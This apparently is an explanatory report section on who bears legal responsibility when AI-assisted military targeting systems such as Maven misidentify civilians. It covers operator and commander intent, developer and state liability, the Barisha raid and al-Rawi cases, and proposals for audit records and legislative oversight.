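While Anthropic's court challenge continues, NSPM-11 has moved policy further towards the Pentagon's position. It requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies whose conduct is repeatedly inconsistent with its policies, according to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary. According to Carahsoft's summary, it also bars vendors from disabling or modifying a system in use without the government's approval. It isn't clear that Anthropic's terms would break this second rule, because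 forbidding a use in a contract is different from turning the software off. Even if Anthropic wins in court, the Pentagon could presumably still buy from suppliers that accept its conditions.

The disputed weapons clause, a ban on fully autonomous weapons, would not have prevented the use of Claude that press reports describe. Claude reportedly helped staff rank targets in Maven, and people approved the strikes. The ban would allow this even if staff know little about how often the rankings are wrong.

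## Who answers for a wrong identification

Suppose a targeting system flags a farmer with a hoe as a fighter, an operator approves the strike, and a missile kills him. The operator, the commander who set the cut-off for identifying fighters, the officials who approved the system, its developer and the state all contributed to his death. A court would have to establish something different about each of them, and the criminal cases tend to fail because nobody meant to kill a civilian.

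### The operator

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. An operator who honestly believed that the farmer was a fighter lacked that intent, and she can be acquitted even if her mistake was unreasonable. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (Jain, 2021) describes a "responsibility gap" that arises both when an algorithm carries out an attack and when a person relies on one, because nobody in either case has the mental state that the crime requires.

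National military law can be stricter than international law. Under the American Uniform Code of Military Justice, a court-martial can convict a soldier who kills someone through culpable negligence, or who neglects a duty. The prosecutor must show how the operator fell short of her training and orders. If her orders allowed 20 seconds per target, as one officer described for Lavender, and she used all 20, she has a good defence.

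An operator who supervises an autonomous weapon can also do wrong by failing to stop it. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes a hypothetical weapon that is supposed to attack tanks but targets a bus full of civilians. Suppose the operator sees this and could stop the weapon, but doesn't. According to Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), liability for an omission seems to cover only crimes defined by their result. Under Additional Protocol I, an unlawful attack is a crime if it causes death or serious injury, so the operator could be liable for failing to stop the weapon. Under the Rome Statute, the crime is directing the attack, whatever the result, so an operator who only watched might escape conviction.

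### Accepting a known error rate

The commander who set the cut-off may have known that some of the people above it were civilians. The table gives the chance that at least one person struck is a civilian, assuming he approves strikes on a whole list and mistakes on the list are independent.

| Precision of the list | 1 strike | 10 strikes | 100 strikes | 1,000 strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
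| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge for a conviction. In its 2014 Katanga judgment, the ICC held that a person who does not aim at a consequence must be virtually certain that it will follow, so recklessness is not enough. A commander who approves 100 strikes from a list that is 90% correct is virtually certain that some civilians will die, and a prosecutor could argue that this meets the standard.

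The prosecutor's argument will probably fail, because the crime is attacking a civilian, and the statute defines knowledge of a circumstance as awareness "that a circumstance exists". The commander believes each man on the list is 90% likely to be a fighter, so he isn't aware that any particular man is a civilian. If he learned that one was, he could remove that man's name without giving up anything he wanted. This defence isn't available to a commander who knows that a particular man is a farmer and has him killed anyway. Under the prosecutor's argument, almost any commander who fought for long enough would also be a criminal, since even with 99.9% precision, there is a 99% chance that 5,000 strikes would target at least one civilian.

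The commander's not knowing who the victims are can't be the whole difference. Someone who poisons ten of the 100 bottles in a shop doesn't know who will die either, but he is still a murderer. He wanted those ten bottles to be poisonous, whereas the commander would have spared the ten civilians if he could have identified them. A commander who could have identified them by spending an hour on each name, and didn't bother, is harder to defend.

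Recklessness, which here means foreseeing a harmful result as possible and accepting it, describes him better. Additional Protocol I makes it a crime to attack civilians "wilfully", and the Red Cross commentary on the protocol reads this to include recklessness but not ordinary negligence. The Yugoslavia tribunal adopted that reading in its Galić judgment, but the tribunal has since closed. Neither the United States nor Israel belongs to the International Criminal Court, although the court claims jurisdiction over crimes in the territory of its members, which include Palestine. For most soldiers, then, whether recklessness is enough for a conviction depends on their own country's courts.

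No court has said what error rate makes a commander reckless. In its 2004 Blaškić judgment, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that someone who gives an order must be aware of a "substantial likelihood" that a crime will follow to be liable, and that knowing of "any kind of risk, however low" is not enough. A Lawfare review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven reports that the early software's detections were wrong more than half the time. A commander who knew this and struck on a detection alone would surely have been reckless, while one whose software was wrong 1% of the time and whose troops were under fire surely would not. Between these cases, much should depend on whether the commander had time for another check.

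The prosecutor also has to prove that the commander knew of the risk. He may have seen an average error rate of 10% when the rate was 35% among the men he added by lowering the cut-off. The legal scholar Marta Bo examined this problem for semi-autonomous weapons and decision support in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021). She thinks recklessness better captures people who knowingly accept such risks. The Asser Institute's summary, *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, adds that even this lower standard would often not be met when people work with machines, because the machine changes what they can notice.

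A recklessness standard could encourage armies to buy software that doesn't display its uncertainty. An operator who fires after her screen has shown "rifle: 55%" leaves proof that she knew of the doubt. Showing only "rifle" would remove that proof and so protect her, unless the law also punishes people who should have known.

### The commander's duty to control others

Commanders can also be liable for crimes their subordinates commit. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces this doctrine to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whose troops had committed atrocities in the Philippines. A prosecutor must show that the commander had control over his subordinates, knew or should have known of their crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them.

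The first obstacle to holding a commander responsible is that a subordinate must have committed a crime. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) points out that a robot cannot have a criminal state of mind, so its commander has no crime to prevent. A decision support system has a human operator, but if she made an honest mistake, she hasn't committed a crime either, so her superior can't be held responsible for failing to prevent one.

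The second obstacle is what the commander knew. The Rome Statute holds military commanders responsible if they "should have known", whereas the Yugoslavia tribunal required information that actually put them on notice. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), a paper on autonomous cyber weapons, concludes that knowing what a system could do would not have satisfied the tribunal, and that a fast system may produce no warning before it does harm. This is less of an obstacle after the first few mistakes. If staff have told a commander that the software keeps mistaking hoes for rifles and he leaves the cut-off where it is, his legal position is much worse.

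### Officials and developers

The officials who approved the system could be liable for assisting a war crime, but the ICC requires that they acted in order to make the crime easier to commit, which is very hard to prove against people who signed a test report years earlier. Political or administrative sanctions are more realistic. A minister can dismiss an official who approved a weapon without adequate tests, and Directive 3000.09 identifies which American officials have to approve an autonomous weapon, though not who has to approve software used in an office to rank targets.

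Developers are just as unlikely to meet the test for criminal liability, so lawyers have looked at civil claims. Rethinking SLIC, a website on liability for international crimes, notes that a negligence claim doesn't require a guilty mind. The farmer's family would have to show that the developer owed him a duty of care, that it breached that duty, for instance by never testing the classifier on farm tools, and that the breach caused his death. The developer can reply that the army chose the cut-off, used the software in the wrong place or ignored its warnings.

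American courts make it hard for victims to sue over a wrong identification. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of the victims sued the United States and the companies that had built the ship's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both claims because the deaths resulted from combat. The philosopher Peter Asaro told the Future of Life Institute that the US military could sue a supplier for a bad product, but that a wrongly targeted victim is in a different position. The military may therefore be the only party with a practical claim against the developer, and it has little reason to publicize that its software killed the wrong person.

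### The state

The attacking state's responsibility doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. Under the international rules on state responsibility, whatever a state's armed forces do counts as an act of the state. Malik and colleagues observe that it therefore doesn't matter who or what carried out the attack. The farmer's country would still have to prove that the attack broke the law, for example by showing that the attackers skipped a feasible check. If they took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake, the attacking state has probably broken no rule and owes nothing.

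Even a strong claim needs a court that will hear it. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and most national courts won't try a foreign state for its acts of war. Iran sued the United States at the International Court over Flight 655, and the two countries settled in 1996. The United States paid $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without admitting legal responsibility. Those families had a government willing to pursue their case for years, and there was never any doubt about which ship had shot down the plane.

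The American law professor Rebecca Crootof, in *War torts* (2016), proposes to close part of this gap by making states liable for serious violations of the law of war caused by autonomous weapons, whether or not anyone was at fault. She argues that these weapons will inevitably cause such violations without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and that nobody can or should be criminally liable for them. The owner of a dangerous factory can similarly be liable for an explosion that nobody could have prevented. Her second article, *War Torts* (2022), extends the argument to all weapons. She points out that no one is liable when a lawful attack kills civilians unintentionally, and proposes an international remedy for the victims. *War Torts, Autonomous Weapon Systems, and Liability* proposes a limited form of strict liability that would also cover semi-autonomous weapons.

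Liability without fault would give armies a reason to measure their error rates. Suppose a state owes $1 million for each civilian it kills by mistake, and its list of 1,000 names is 90% correct. Striking everyone would cost it $100 million. If an extra hour on each name would find half the mistakes, the checks would save $50 million, and at $100 an hour they would cost $100,000. Even if families could prove only one case in 50, the expected saving would be $1 million. (The higher cost would be the delay, which an army has to value for itself.)

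Under Crootof's scheme, a rich state might simply pay and carry on. States would also have to agree to the scheme, and those with the most advanced weapons have the least reason to. Perhaps most importantly, a state that must pay for every civilian it kills has a stronger motive to say that the dead were fighters. Families would not have to prove fault, but they would still have to prove whose missile killed their relative and that the relative was a civilian.

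### Is there a gap?

Some argue that AI targeting creates an accountability gap because machines separate the harm from any guilty mind. The usual reply is that commanders remain responsible because people decide to use the system, choose its cut-off and approve its targets. Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* (2024) quotes Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as saying that every step involving AI "has a human checking in at the end".

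The reply is correct about who has the legal duties, and an army can remove a careless commander without convicting him. But it doesn't establish the guilty mind that a criminal court needs. The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, who defends autonomous weapons, replies that the problem isn't new, because soldiers also kill civilians by mistake and often face no punishment. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) disputes the claims that autonomous weapons will be far more accurate than people and that mistakes in war must always leave accountability gaps.

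Heller is right that honest mistakes went unpunished long before this software existed. But the software can divide the relevant knowledge among several people, which does seem new. A developer may know that the classifier does badly in snow, the commander that it is snowing, and the operator only that the screen is labeling the object a tank. Together they know enough to hold fire, but none of them is reckless. A soldier who shoots at a shape in a snowstorm knows all of it himself. An army can close much of this gap by giving the developer's test results to the commander and the operator, who could then no longer say they didn't know about the classifier's weakness.

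### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the hideout of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Barakat Ahmad Barakat says that two friends were driving him home from work at an olive press when American aircraft fired on their van. His friends died, and he lost his right hand. According to Shabibi, whose account of Maven's part in the raid relies on Manson's book, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack.

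The Pentagon rejected Barakat's claim in a confidential June 2020 report, which NPR, the American public broadcaster, obtained by suing. The report concluded that the men had shown hostile intent by ignoring warning shots. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) found that the shots had landed 15 to 20 metres ahead of the van. Even at 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. A pilot thought he saw secondary explosions, which would have suggested weapons on board, but the investigators could not establish what they were. An analyst recommended a top-secret annex on why the men counted as fighters, but Central Command later found no record that anyone had written it.

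The reviewers also faulted the victims' evidence for lacking metadata, such as the time and place a photograph was taken. An Airwars researcher writes in Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* that Airwars had found no demand for metadata in 93 earlier requests for information or, apparently, in 1,300 earlier reviews. Social media sites usually strip this data from pictures, so few victims could meet the standard.

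NPR's account of the report doesn't mention Maven, and what the software displayed isn't publicly known. If it drew a box marked "vehicle", the label was correct, and any mistake was in the human judgement that the van was a threat. If it marked the van as hostile, or an officer interpreted an alert that way during a raid, the software may have contributed to the deaths. An inquiry would focus on different people in each case.

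Central Command said in 2024 that a second review was nearly finished and would make a "final determination" of the men's status, according to NPR's *Pentagon reinvestigating if troops killed civilians in its 2019 Baghdadi raid*. Shabibi reports that the results never came out.

### The student in Iraq

Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, died in western Iraq on the night of 2 February 2024, when American forces struck more than 85 targets there and in Syria. His brother says a strike hit a parked car a few metres from him. The military acknowledged killing him unintentionally and sent the family a letter of condolence, but the brother says it paid them nothing. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) describes him as apparently the first civilian any military has admitted killing in an AI-assisted strike.

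The claim that AI was involved depends on a statement by Moore. The National's *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen* (2024) reports her saying that algorithms helped narrow down the targets for more than 85 strikes that night. The military announced the same number of targets, so her statement appears to cover all of them. But Central Command told Airwars that there was "no indication" of AI in the targeting, and then that it had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. The second answer makes the first much less reassuring. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and says that none examined the technology behind a target, so the investigators may have seen no sign of AI because they didn't look for one.

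It isn't clear that this was a wrong identification. If the car was a proper target, al-Rawi was a bystander, and the question is whether the attackers should have known he was there. If Maven or an analyst misidentified an ordinary car as a military one, the whole strike was an error. Central Command could have settled this by saying what the car was and how it became a target.

### What a record would have to contain

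An inquiry into either case would need a few facts that software can save automatically:

| Record | What an inquiry could learn |
|---|---|
| Model version | Whether anyone had tested this version in similar conditions |
| Score | How the target ranked against others |
| Stated confidence | How much doubt the reviewer saw |
| Cut-off, and who set it | Whether a stricter setting would have left the target out |
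| Age of the data | How likely it was that the evidence was out of date |
| Reviewer | Whom to question |
| Time spent | Whether a real check was possible |

The system should also save the image or file behind the score, so that investigators can run the same model on it again. The seven entries would need little storage, perhaps a kilobyte per target, or five megabytes a day for 5,000 targets. The images would take far more space, but armies keep many of them anyway. Labelling the use of AI is also possible, because the agency that runs Maven's computer vision already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products.

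With these records, Central Command could have answered Airwars in minutes. For Barisha, they would show what Maven displayed and how many seconds passed before the commander called in the attack. For Minab, the most useful entry would have been the age of the data.

Logs can also mislead. If an entry shows that an operator spent 20 seconds on a target, she looks like the person to blame, even though a superior may have told her to check 1,000 names by evening. The record should therefore include her orders and the length of her queue. Staff who know that someone is timing them may also keep each target open for a minute without looking at it. And no log can show whether Barakat was a farm worker. Somebody has to talk to him to find that out, and the Pentagon apparently never did before it rejected his claim.

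### Secrecy and legislatures

An enemy could exploit some of these details, which is a reason to restrict who reads the records but not to avoid keeping them. A committee of legislators with security clearance could read them in private.

Malik and colleagues propose that a government notify such a committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon. The notice would confirm that officials had assessed proportionality, and would describe the intended targets and foreseeable side effects. Committee members could then question the reviewers behind closed doors, since a false story is harder to keep up under questioning than in a written summary. The idea would also suit other autonomous weapons, but it wouldn't cover Maven or Lavender, because it applies only to systems that act without a person approving each attack. A legislature could extend it by requiring a notice whenever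 an army starts using a new targeting program or lowers a cut-off.

Existing law is an obstacle. Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in six democracies and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. The laws that give these committees access to secret files often exclude particular operations that are still under way. Reports on finished strikes might avoid that problem, but they would come too late to stop a bad system early.

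Without such powers, legislators depend on the goodwill of the armed forces. After the Minab strike, 46 Senate Democrats wrote to the Pentagon, as did the House Democrats who asked about Maven. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reported on 24 March that they were still waiting for an official explanation. The Pentagon does not have to answer a letter from members of the minority party, but a committee with majority support can issue a subpoena.

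NPR's reporting on Barisha also led Representative Sara Jacobs to introduce a bill in 2023 that would make the Pentagon review cases of civilian harm since 2011, including those from Maven's first years in Iraq, Syria and Somalia. If nobody saved what the software displayed, the reviewers would have to rely on the memories of the people who watched the screens.
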